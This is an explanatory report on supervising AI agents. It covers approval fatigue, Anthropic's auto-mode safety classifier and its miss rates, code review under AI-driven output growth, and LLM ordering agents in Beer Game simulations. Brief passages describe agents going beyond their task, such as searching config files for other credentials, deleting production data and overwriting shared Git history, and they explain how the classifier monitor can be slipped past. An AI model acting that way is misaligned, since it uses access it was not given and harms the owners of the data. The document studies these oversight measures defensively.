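Customers can protect themselves much as they would against any other failure by a supplier. A rental firm that saved a list of the next day's reservations every evening would have known who was coming on Saturday morning. Larger customers can also ask a supplier whether its agents can change production data and when it last restored a backup successfully. The question about backups is more useful, because before 24 April Crane would probably have answered the one about agents by saying that his agent worked in staging.

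## Human approval and code review of coding agents' work

A developer can check a coding agent's work by answering approval prompts while it runs, or by reading the finished change before it goes live. A prompt showing `volumeDelete` might have saved PocketOS's data. Both checks depend on people having time to read, and agents now give them much more to read. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

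Anthropic has published figures on how people supervise Claude Code and on the automated check that now replaces most of its approval prompts. This makes the tool unusually well documented, but most of the figures come from the company that sells it.

### How Anthropic measured autonomy

Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study used two sets of records. The first was a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which customers connect their own agents to Claude. These calls came from thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link them into sessions. The second set came from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, but it covered only that one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software work.

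Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the customers' records, so Claude rated them. For each API call, Claude read the instructions and the conversation up to that point, then estimated the risk and the agent's autonomy on scales of 1 to 10 and judged whether a person was involved.

| Claude's estimate | Share of tool calls | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | nearly 50% | Jobs with many small steps count for more |
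| At least one safeguard | 80% | Claude cannot see safeguards outside the text |
| A person involved in some way | 73% | Claude sometimes reported a person where there was none |
| Irreversible | 0.8% | Claude could not see what happened after the call |

When the researchers checked Claude's ratings by hand, the ratings of no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. One cause was human-written text that the agent was only processing, such as a message it had to moderate. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. At least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000, probably had no visible human involvement, though some customers may have checked the results later.

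The 80% figure is also weak evidence of how well the safeguards worked, because a requirement for human approval counts as a safeguard even if the person approves everything.

Claude detected human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

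### What experienced users do differently

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic sees this as trust building gradually, but notes that the default at the time required approval for every action, so some users may simply have been changing the settings to what they wanted.

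The data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out five months later had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust agents from the start, so the increase probably reflects differences between people as well as changes in their habits.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work from one user message until it next stops. Anthropic interprets this difference to mean that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

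Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support this. In 32% of interruptions, users added technical context or corrected the agent. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but Anthropic's list of common reasons has no separate category for stopping a dangerous action. The higher interruption rate shows that experienced users were paying attention at least some of the time, but not that they would have caught a harmful command.

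People watching an agent would also have to react quickly, because a single deletion can finish in less than a second. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

Agents can also stop themselves to ask a question, though an agent that is confident in a wrong guess has no reason to. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 12% of these stops, it asked for missing credentials or access, as the PocketOS agent should have done.

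### Why approval prompts lose their value

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August of that year the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone do not prove carelessness, because someone who read every word would also accept 97% of the prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless.

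Users who approve an agent's commands one by one must read many safe commands to find a dangerous one. Suppose an agent shows 100 prompts a day and one command in 2,000 is dangerous. If reading each prompt carefully takes 15 seconds, the user reads for 25 minutes a day and meets a dangerous command about once every 20 working days, after more than eight hours of reading. Long before then, most people will start clicking "approve" without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue, and will approve dangerous commands as readily as safe ones.

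To test whether people read approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

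Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The habit is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012, which found that people accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs without much thought and that few paid attention to the permissions an app requested at installation.

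Fatigue can explain why the rate fell from 17% to 5%, but not why it started at only 17%. One likely reason is that commands are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. One such prompt showed `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in products people use show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative format.

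People did much better with plain descriptions in Yan's (2026) experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven.

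That figure isn't directly comparable with 13.6%, because Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so they had more reason to stay alert. Some of the actions were also mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance. Still, the gap suggests that people judge better when a prompt describes the consequence in plain language.

Fewer prompts did not help by themselves. In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. The groups were small, with 34 and 44 people, so the difference between them is uncertain, but neither came close to blocking every action that went too far.

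Many developers already bypass permission prompts. According to Anthropic's August figures, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Among users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered any Python or Node program, which can do almost anything. Without an automated check, these users would realistically have no check at all.

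### How auto mode decides

On 14 August, Anthropic made its automated check, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode immediately allows some actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder, where version control usually keeps the old text. It sends most others, including shell commands and web requests, to a language model that acts as a classifier. The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, a second stage reasons through the action and makes the final decision. Auto mode also suspends rules such as one that lets any Python program run, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

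The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and hides the contents of files and web pages so that planted text can't influence it. A separate program scans those contents for prompt injections and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a Git project). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those matching a pattern and tries to delete them. The classifier blocks the deletion because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The harness gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness hands the decision to the user.

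In another case from Anthropic's internal records, an agent hit a login error and started searching configuration files for other tokens. The PocketOS agent found its credential through the same kind of search, which auto mode is designed to block. But a model decides whether to block it, so this safeguard is less dependable than a fixed rule or a token that lacks the necessary permission.

### What auto mode misses

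Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It measured false alarms (harmless actions blocked) and misses (dangerous actions allowed).

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages | Per 1,000 such actions, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary calls | 8.5% | 0.4% | 4 blocked by mistake |
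| Misses, real risky actions | 6.6% | 17% | 170 allowed |
| Misses, artificial data theft | 1.8% | 5.7% | 57 allowed |

The second stage makes the tool much less annoying but also less safe. Out of 1,000 real risky actions, the first stage alone would allow about 66, while the full system allows 170.

The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later. It leaves out actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those.

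The number of harmful actions that get through also depends on how often agents attempt them. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 tool calls are risky. The classifier would block 83 of these and allow 17, but it would also block about 400 harmless calls, so about five in six blocks would be mistakes. If each block prompted the user, users would soon learn to ignore the prompts. Auto mode avoids this because the agent usually responds to a mistaken block by trying another approach.

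In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history, which the request didn't cover. Anthropic had tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

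In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. It let through only six that the testers had rejected, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

This is strong evidence against relying on routine prompts, though the testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer working on a live database might read more carefully. Anthropic also chose clearly dangerous commands, which may have been easier for the classifier to judge than the ambiguous requests that led to its misses in the earlier test.

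Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode. If people kept manual approval for their most sensitive systems, mistakes in those sessions would look worse for that reason alone.

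Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Coding agents can also prompt users less often without a classifier. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's figure that approving commands automatically inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Agents can also ask the user to approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they give plans more thought, although some of those rejections will be about design preferences. An approved plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent's later commands will match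 it.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

With auto mode, more of the checking happens after the work is finished. Developers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before someone merges them into the shared code. Anthropic says users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The robotics company Nuro runs agents overnight and has their pull requests ready for review in the morning.

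*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how code review changed as output grew at an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. Its developers first used mainly Cursor, then Claude Code. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

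At one company, active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month and attributed part of that increase, a 1.46-fold rise, to AI tools. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

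The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Reviewers had more pull requests to read, and each was typically longer. The company's total volume rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which roughly doubled the load on each reviewer.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
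|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. For every 100 pull requests the company used to produce, about 11 had no human review. It now produces about 310, and about 99 have none, a ninefold increase. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, so reviewers were doing more work than before.

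The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. That would be surprising if they were examining the additional code as closely as before. Still, approval without comment doesn't prove that a reviewer failed to read the change, since a good change may need no comment.

People seem to have paid real attention to the AI-authored changes they did review. These changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. The company kept pace mainly by sending a smaller share of its changes through detailed human review. Among the changes that still received detailed review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase.

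### What a flat revert rate shows about quality

Reverts, which are changes that remove an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of the study than at the beginning. If weaker review had let through a lot of bad code, that share should have risen. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues describe this as essentially flat, although the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%.

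These figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. A collapse would have broken the company's software often enough for developers to notice, and developers often fix broken software by removing the latest change.

But a revert happens only after someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change. A security hole that no attacker has found will not cause one, nor will code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. Developers may also fix a fault with a new change, especially if other work already depends on the faulty one. Bug fixes per developer increased 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. The company's records do not show whether these were old bugs that developers now had time to fix or new ones that AI had introduced.

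He et al. tried to distinguish between these explanations by tracking what developers did after merging code. Within a week of merging AI-authored work, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code than after merging other work. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been more active in general rather than fixing more mistakes. This is reassuring, but the test couldn't show whether a fix was in the same file, and it didn't count fixes by other people.

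The number of faults can grow even if the fault rate stays flat. If two in every 100 changes are faulty, a company that goes from 100 changes a month to 310 goes from two faulty changes to about six. Its customers then experience more faults, even though the average change is as good as before. He et al. had no records of outages or customer complaints, which would show this more directly.

### Supervision or lost scrutiny

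Anthropic argues that people don't need to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval for everything would create friction without necessarily improving safety. Its own employees' use of Claude Code supports this to some extent. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The argument is convincing for individual commands, because approval prompts stopped only 13.6% of dangerous ones. Replacing them with a check that stopped 89% is an improvement even if the person now sees less.

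The argument is weaker for finished code. A developer who stops approving steps can still supervise by examining the result, but human review of results declined at the company He and colleagues studied. The automated reviewers may have caught at least as many faults as the people they replaced, but the study did not measure their accuracy, so the main evidence that they were good enough is the company's low revert rate. A model that reviews its own changes may also miss the same mistake twice. The evidence therefore suggests that code review has lost some scrutiny, though how much harm this does is still unknown.

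The company was also unusual in having generous budgets and many new projects. Software is easier to supervise this way than most work because developers can run tests on it. Anthropic acknowledges that the same shift may be slower in fields such as law or medicine, where checking an agent's output can take a lot of effort.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the amount and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. A correction to a help page could reasonably skip it, but a change to payments or database permissions should not. To decide which changes need a human reviewer, a company could test its reviewers as Anthropic tested its prompts, by inserting known faults into some pull requests and counting how many the people and the automated reviewers each catch. It would remove any remaining faults before release.

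## Ordering agents in a simulated supply chain

Some companies already let AI agents order goods. A developer can test a coding agent's change before releasing it, but a company may not learn whether an order was right until weeks later, when the supplier has already acted on it. Researchers therefore study ordering agents in a simulation, where they can repeat the same months of trading and compare the results.

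In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all the human players in a management exercise called the Beer Game with AI agents. On average the agents ran the supply chain more cheaply than student teams had. But when the researchers repeated the game under identical conditions, some runs cost more than twice the average.

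### How the Beer Game works

Business schools have used the Beer Game since the 1960s. A retailer sells beer to customers and buys it from a wholesaler, the wholesaler buys from a distributor, and the distributor buys from a factory. Every week, the first three decide how many cases to order, and the factory decides how many to produce. Only the retailer sees customer demand, while the others see just the orders they receive. The players may not talk to each other.

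In the instructions Long and colleagues gave their agents, a firm pays 0.50 a week for each case it holds in stock and 1.00 a week for each case in its backlog, meaning cases it owes but cannot deliver. Delays make it hard to balance these two costs. An order takes one week to reach the supplier and the goods take two more to arrive, so a firm that runs short has to wait at least three weeks for the extra cases it orders.

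Suppose the wholesaler is 10 cases short and orders 10 extra. A week later the shelf is still empty. A player who looks only at the shelf orders another 10, and does the same the week after, so 30 extra cases arrive where 10 would have been enough. Meanwhile, the distributor sees its incoming orders jump and orders even more from the factory. Later, they all stop ordering while they sell off the surplus.

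In the bullwhip effect, swings in orders grow as the orders pass from retailer to factory. A single change in customer demand can start it. In the standard game, customers buy four cases a week for four weeks, then eight a week until the end.

### Thirty identical runs

In the agents' version, a separate copy of a language model runs each firm. Every week, software sends each agent its stock, its backlog, the order it has just received, its last order and its last delivery. The agent replies with a number of cases, and the software places the order without human approval.

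Long and colleagues played the 25-week game 30 times with each of three models, keeping the demand, instructions and rules the same. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's small Qwen-3 4B. The standard deviation in the table measures how far a run's cost typically was from the average.

| Model | Average total cost | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of average | Most expensive run |
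|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 1,772 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 2,103 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 406 | 26% | 2,847 |

Long and colleagues write that this variation reaches 45%, but their table lists 52% for Llama 4 Maverick. The table is right, since 2,103 is 52% of 4,026.

These averages cover 30 runs, but a company would go through the half-year only once and could pay far more than the average. A company that budgeted for GPT-5 mini's average cost of 3,927 could have ended up with a bill of 8,644. Qwen-3 4B was much cheaper and its costs varied less, but its worst run still cost 80% more than its average.

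Older models did far worse. In a 20-week version of the game, GPT-4o mini's costs averaged 7,093, while its successor, GPT-5 mini, averaged 2,142, or 70% less. Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

### The student teams

For a human benchmark, Long and colleagues used 12 games played by groups of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people in total. The student groups' costs averaged 3,207 over 20 weeks. The best agent set-up, which combined Qwen with a spending cap and information about customer demand, averaged 652. The claim that agents cut costs by up to 80% comes from this comparison. It isn't entirely clear which Qwen model was used, because the text names Qwen-3 4B but the detailed results label the same figures "Qwen2.5 3B Instruct".

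A few disastrous games raised the student average, but the median group's costs were only 1,735. Seven of the 11 groups in the average had lower costs than GPT-5 mini's average of 2,142, so the claim that this model outperformed people is weak. This comparison slightly disadvantages the agents, because GPT-5 mini's average includes its own bad runs. The evidence for Qwen is much stronger, since it averaged 728 even without the cap or the extra information, and only one student group had lower costs. The best set-up's costs were about 62% below the median group's.

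The researchers left out a twelfth group of students, whose costs reached 208,920. Including it would have raised the student average above 20,000, so the omission made the agents look less impressive. Even without that group, the standard deviation of the students' costs was about 90% of their average, a higher ratio than for any of the three models in the table.

The students were therefore less consistent than the agents. But each group consisted of different people, while the agents' runs repeated the same model and instructions. A company would expect a single experienced planner to make roughly the same decision each time when given the same stock and orders.

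There is even less human data for the 25-week game. Long and colleagues give an average cost of 6,739, but the six results they list average about 6,239. They excluded a seventh group whose costs rose from 6,259 after 20 weeks to 79,879 after 25, which shows how quickly costs can grow once orders start to amplify each other. The small number of games is probably a bigger problem than the use of students as players, because earlier experiments that Long and colleagues cite found that managers and students get similar results in the Beer Game.

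### How differences between runs grow

Researchers measure the ordinary bullwhip effect within a single run. They calculate the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of each firm's weekly orders and divide it by the variance for the firm it supplies. A ratio above 1 means that the swings in orders grew at that step.

Long and colleagues introduced a second measure, the agent bullwhip, which compares runs instead of weeks. It is the growth, up the supply chain and over time, of differences between agents' orders in repeated runs with identical demand. For week 15, for example, they take the retailer's order from each of the 30 runs and calculate the variance of those 30 numbers. They do the same for the wholesaler and divide:

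ratio = variance of the wholesaler's week-15 orders across runs ÷ variance of the retailer's week-15 orders across runs

If the ratio is above 1, the wholesaler's orders vary more between runs than the retailer's. Multiplying the ratios for successive steps gives the growth in variance along the whole chain. For example, if the retailer's orders have a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of two cases) and the variance doubles at each of the three steps to the factory, it rises to 8, then 16, then 32. The factory's variance is eight times the retailer's, and its standard deviation is about 2.8 times as large, or 5.7 cases.

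A supply chain can have the bullwhip effect without agent bullwhip, or agent bullwhip without the bullwhip effect. If a factory's orders swing between 0 and 40 cases in the same way in every run, the chain has a strong bullwhip effect but no agent bullwhip, and the factory's owner can plan for the swings. If the factory orders a steady 5 cases a week in one run and a steady 15 in another, its orders don't swing within either run, but nobody can predict which amount it will order.

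In the 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 hardly differed from run to run. The wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. Each firm's orders also varied more between runs as the weeks passed. If a distributor orders three more cases in one run than in another, its stock will differ between the two runs a few weeks later, so the agent receives different figures and makes a different decision again. Getting feedback on their costs throughout did not make the agents more consistent.

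### Variation from customers and variation from agents

Outside the laboratory, a factory's orders would vary both because customers change what they buy and because agents decide differently in the same situation. Long and colleagues separate these causes with a standard result in probability, the law of total variance:

total variance = variance of the average order between demand patterns + average variance within each demand pattern

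Suppose a season is equally likely to be quiet or busy, and the factory orders an average of 4 cases a week in quiet seasons and 12 in busy ones. Each average is 4 cases from the overall average of 8, so the demand-driven variance is 4², or 16. Suppose also that if the same season were repeated many times, the agents' orders would have a standard deviation of 3 cases. This adds a decision-driven variance of 3², or 9. The total variance is 25, so the standard deviation is 5 cases. Better sales forecasts could reduce only the demand-driven variance.

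To isolate the agents' effect, the researchers ran the game with customers buying exactly four cases every week. The agents' orders still differed between runs, slightly at the retailer and more further up the chain and later in the game. Since demand never changed, the agents must have caused all of these differences.

Long and colleagues also show mathematically how small errors can add up. In their model, each firm orders enough to bring its stock, plus goods on order and minus its backlog, up to a target. Each week the target contains a small random error with variance σ². If the target is one case too high one week and correct the next, the firm orders one case too many and then one too few. Every order therefore includes this week's error minus last week's, and the variance of the retailer's orders is 2σ².

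The wholesaler bases its forecast on these orders, which multiplies their variance by a factor of at least Γ, and it adds an error of its own. If all four firms make errors of the same size, the factory's order variance is at least

2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + Γ³)

Γ is always greater than 1, and it rises when firms hold more stock to cover longer delays or react more strongly to recent orders. If Γ is 2, the factory's variance is at least 15 times the retailer's. If Γ is barely above 1, the factory's variance is still about four times the retailer's, because each of the four firms adds an error.

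The model simplifies a good deal. For example, it allows negative orders and assumes that every firm follows the same kind of formula, though Long and colleagues do not claim that language models do. It shows that inconsistent decisions can be enough to produce an agent bullwhip, but the experiment with constant demand is better evidence that this happens with actual language models.

### Why majority votes did not help

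A common remedy for an inconsistent model is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order. The runs still differed substantially and contained extreme orders. Using the median answer instead gave similar results.

They conclude that the model has no stable policy for ordering stock. It makes systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to a backlog or failing to count goods in transit, and repeats them when asked again. These repeated mistakes can't fully explain why the runs differ, because a mistake repeated identically in every run would raise costs without causing any variation between runs.

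A divided vote would make the runs differ. Suppose about half the answers take the goods in transit into account and recommend ordering nothing, while the other half ignore them and recommend 12 cases. Both the most common answer among 100 and the median are then almost a matter of chance. One run orders nothing, another orders 12 cases, and the delays widen the difference. Researchers could check this by counting the votes in the first few weeks, before the runs have drifted apart.

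### Other experiments with the same game

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) also found a bullwhip effect when they tested whether agents behave like people. They ran each set-up 32 times, with each run lasting 20 weeks and customers buying a random number of cases between 0 and 8. The figures below are the variance of orders within a run when agents and people could see only their own firm's information. The human results come from earlier experiments at two American universities.

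| Players | Average order variance | Median order variance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 14 |
| People, UT Dallas | 8,434 | 20 |
| People, Wisconsin–Madison | 1,148 | 31 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the agents were much more stable than people. The averages support this, but most of the gap comes from a handful of people who placed enormous orders. The medians are close, and GPT-4.1's is higher than the Dallas players'. Avoiding enormous orders is still an advantage for whoever has to fill them. Every model's average was more than twice its median, so the agents had costly extremes too, though on a smaller scale.

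The experiment also supports one of Long and colleagues' explanations. A sensible player treats a case in transit much like a case in stock, because both will be available soon. In every set-up Jiang and colleagues tested, the agents reduced their orders less for goods in transit than for goods in stock. People make the same mistake, which is how the wholesaler in the earlier example ended up with 30 cases instead of 10.

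Giving a stronger model to the wholesaler, the distributor or the manufacturer alone lowered that firm's costs but raised the chain's total costs. The stronger agent protected its own firm better, but it still relied on distorted orders and passed more of the disturbance on to others. The exception was the retailer, which sees customer demand directly. Upgrading it alone made orders moderately steadier. When all four firms switched from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, the chain's total costs fell by 35%. A company that upgrades only its own ordering agent could therefore cut its own costs without noticing that its partners' costs have risen by more.

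*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five older models on a range of inventory problems and found a bullwhip effect in all of them. It measured the effect as a ratio of standard deviations. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest ratios, 19.2 and 28.6, which are about 370 and 820 when squared for comparison with variance ratios. Yet the same model did best in a simpler test, in which a seller orders stock once for a single selling period, and was the only one that showed no tendency there to stay too close to average demand. Testing an agent on single orders may therefore reveal little about how it will behave in a supply chain.

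### What information the agents should share

The usual remedy for the bullwhip effect is to let every firm see more of the chain. Long and colleagues added a central agent that passed on information but made no decisions. When it gave every firm the current week's customer demand, costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick, 7% for Qwen and 38% for GPT-4o mini.

Giving GPT-4o mini five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how demand varied cut its costs by 69%, but the newer models did worse with this extra information than with current demand alone. Information about stock and goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

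Jiang and colleagues found almost the opposite. When they showed every agent the stock and backlog of all four firms, order variance fell for all four models, and GPT-5's total costs fell by 27%. However, they also changed the instructions: agents without the shared data were told to decide solely on their own firm's situation, while agents with it were told to make "globally optimal decisions". Some of the improvement may have come from the new goal.

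The results for older models are also mixed. In *AIM-Bench*, sharing information reduced Qwen-2.5's two ratios from 13.8 to 4.5 and from 23.1 to 10.7. GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero, but Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model copying its partners' actions, so a low ratio doesn't always mean good decisions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated a well-known human experiment with 11 models, and only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini reproduced the benefit of sharing stock information.

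Part of this disagreement comes from how strict the statistical tests were. Zhang and colleagues counted a difference only if the probability of seeing one that large was below 1% when sharing had no effect. Jiang and colleagues accepted 5%. On the ranking test that Jiang and colleagues report, only DeepSeek-V3 would have passed at 1%. But DeepSeek-V3 was also one of the models that failed in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so the set-up must matter too. Current customer demand is the safest information to share, since it helped all four models that Long and colleagues tried it with.

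The wording of the goal also affected the models unevenly. Asking GPT-4o mini to minimise a weighted average of backlog and holding costs, instead of total costs, reduced its costs by 44%. Long and colleagues describe the effect on more advanced models as negligible, but in their detailed results the new wording raised GPT-5 mini's costs by 22% and Qwen's by 70%. A company that changes models should therefore retest its instructions, even if they worked well before.

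### A cap on spending

The software enforces a spending cap by rejecting any order that the firm's remaining budget can't cover. In the 20-week game, the cap reduced average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini, 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and 3% for Qwen. It works by stopping panic orders. If a wholesaler that has run out of beer can't order 200 cases, the distributor never receives that order or passes an even larger one to the factory.

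The cap did more for Qwen in the 25-week game, where disturbances have longer to build up. It cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%. The variation between runs, as a share of the average, fell from 26% to 12%. The cap needed no training, so companies can use one with models they can't retrain, such as OpenAI's.

The right spending cap is harder to choose outside a simulation, because a company doesn't know in advance what it will sell. Long and colleagues limited total spending to twice total customer demand. They knew that customers would buy 184 cases over the 25-week game, so the cap allowed for about 368. If demand tripled, this cap would block orders that the company needed, and the company would pay for the backlog.

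A cap on the total also does little to prevent a single bad order early on. An agent could spend most of its budget in week 6, flood the chain with orders, and have no money left in week 20. A second limit, capping each order at a few times recent sales, would catch this and be easier to adjust as demand changes.

### Training the agents together

Long and colleagues also trained Qwen-3 4B on the game with a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and a score determines which of its decisions become more likely. The model played a group of simulated games with random demand. For each decision, the software added up the costs from that week to the end of the game and compared the total with the totals that followed the same firm's decision in the same week of the other games.

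Suppose the distributor's costs after week 10 are 200, 240, 300 and 340 in four games, an average of 270. Training makes the week-10 orders from the first two games more likely and those from the last two less likely. Because the comparison includes all later costs, an order that fills the shelf in week 10 but causes a surplus in week 16 gets a poor score. All four firms used the same model, so it learned from every position in the chain.

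The researchers then tested the trained model on the standard game, 30 times as before.

| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks | Average total cost | Deviation as share of average | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Untrained, with spending cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Trained on all four positions | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Training produced the lowest costs, and no firm ordered as many as 100 cases in any week, even without a cap. The cap alone made the runs about as consistent as training did and achieved more than half of training's cost saving. Using both brought only a small further improvement.

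Training a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs failed. The chain cost more to run than with the untrained model, and extreme orders continued. Long and colleagues conclude that good training depends on information about costs across the whole system. But of the several ways they tried to score the shared model, the best one, which produced the 952, scored each firm on its own later costs, not on the chain's total. This suggests that the separate models failed because they lacked experience from the other positions. Independent companies might therefore get much of the benefit by training one model on everybody's data, though many would be as reluctant to share that data as their costs.

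The test was also fairly easy. Average demand in training ranged from 5 to 20 cases a week, which includes the standard game's eight. The test doesn't show how the trained agents would handle a sudden order for 200 cases.

### The missing comparison with a simple rule

Companies had formulas for ordering stock long before language models existed. One of the simplest is the base-stock rule, under which a firm orders enough each week to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to a fixed level. According to *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026), this rule is optimal for a single firm whose holding and backlog costs rise in proportion to the number of cases, as they do in the Beer Game. Long and colleagues use a more elaborate version of the rule in their mathematical model, but they compare their agents' costs only with students' costs.

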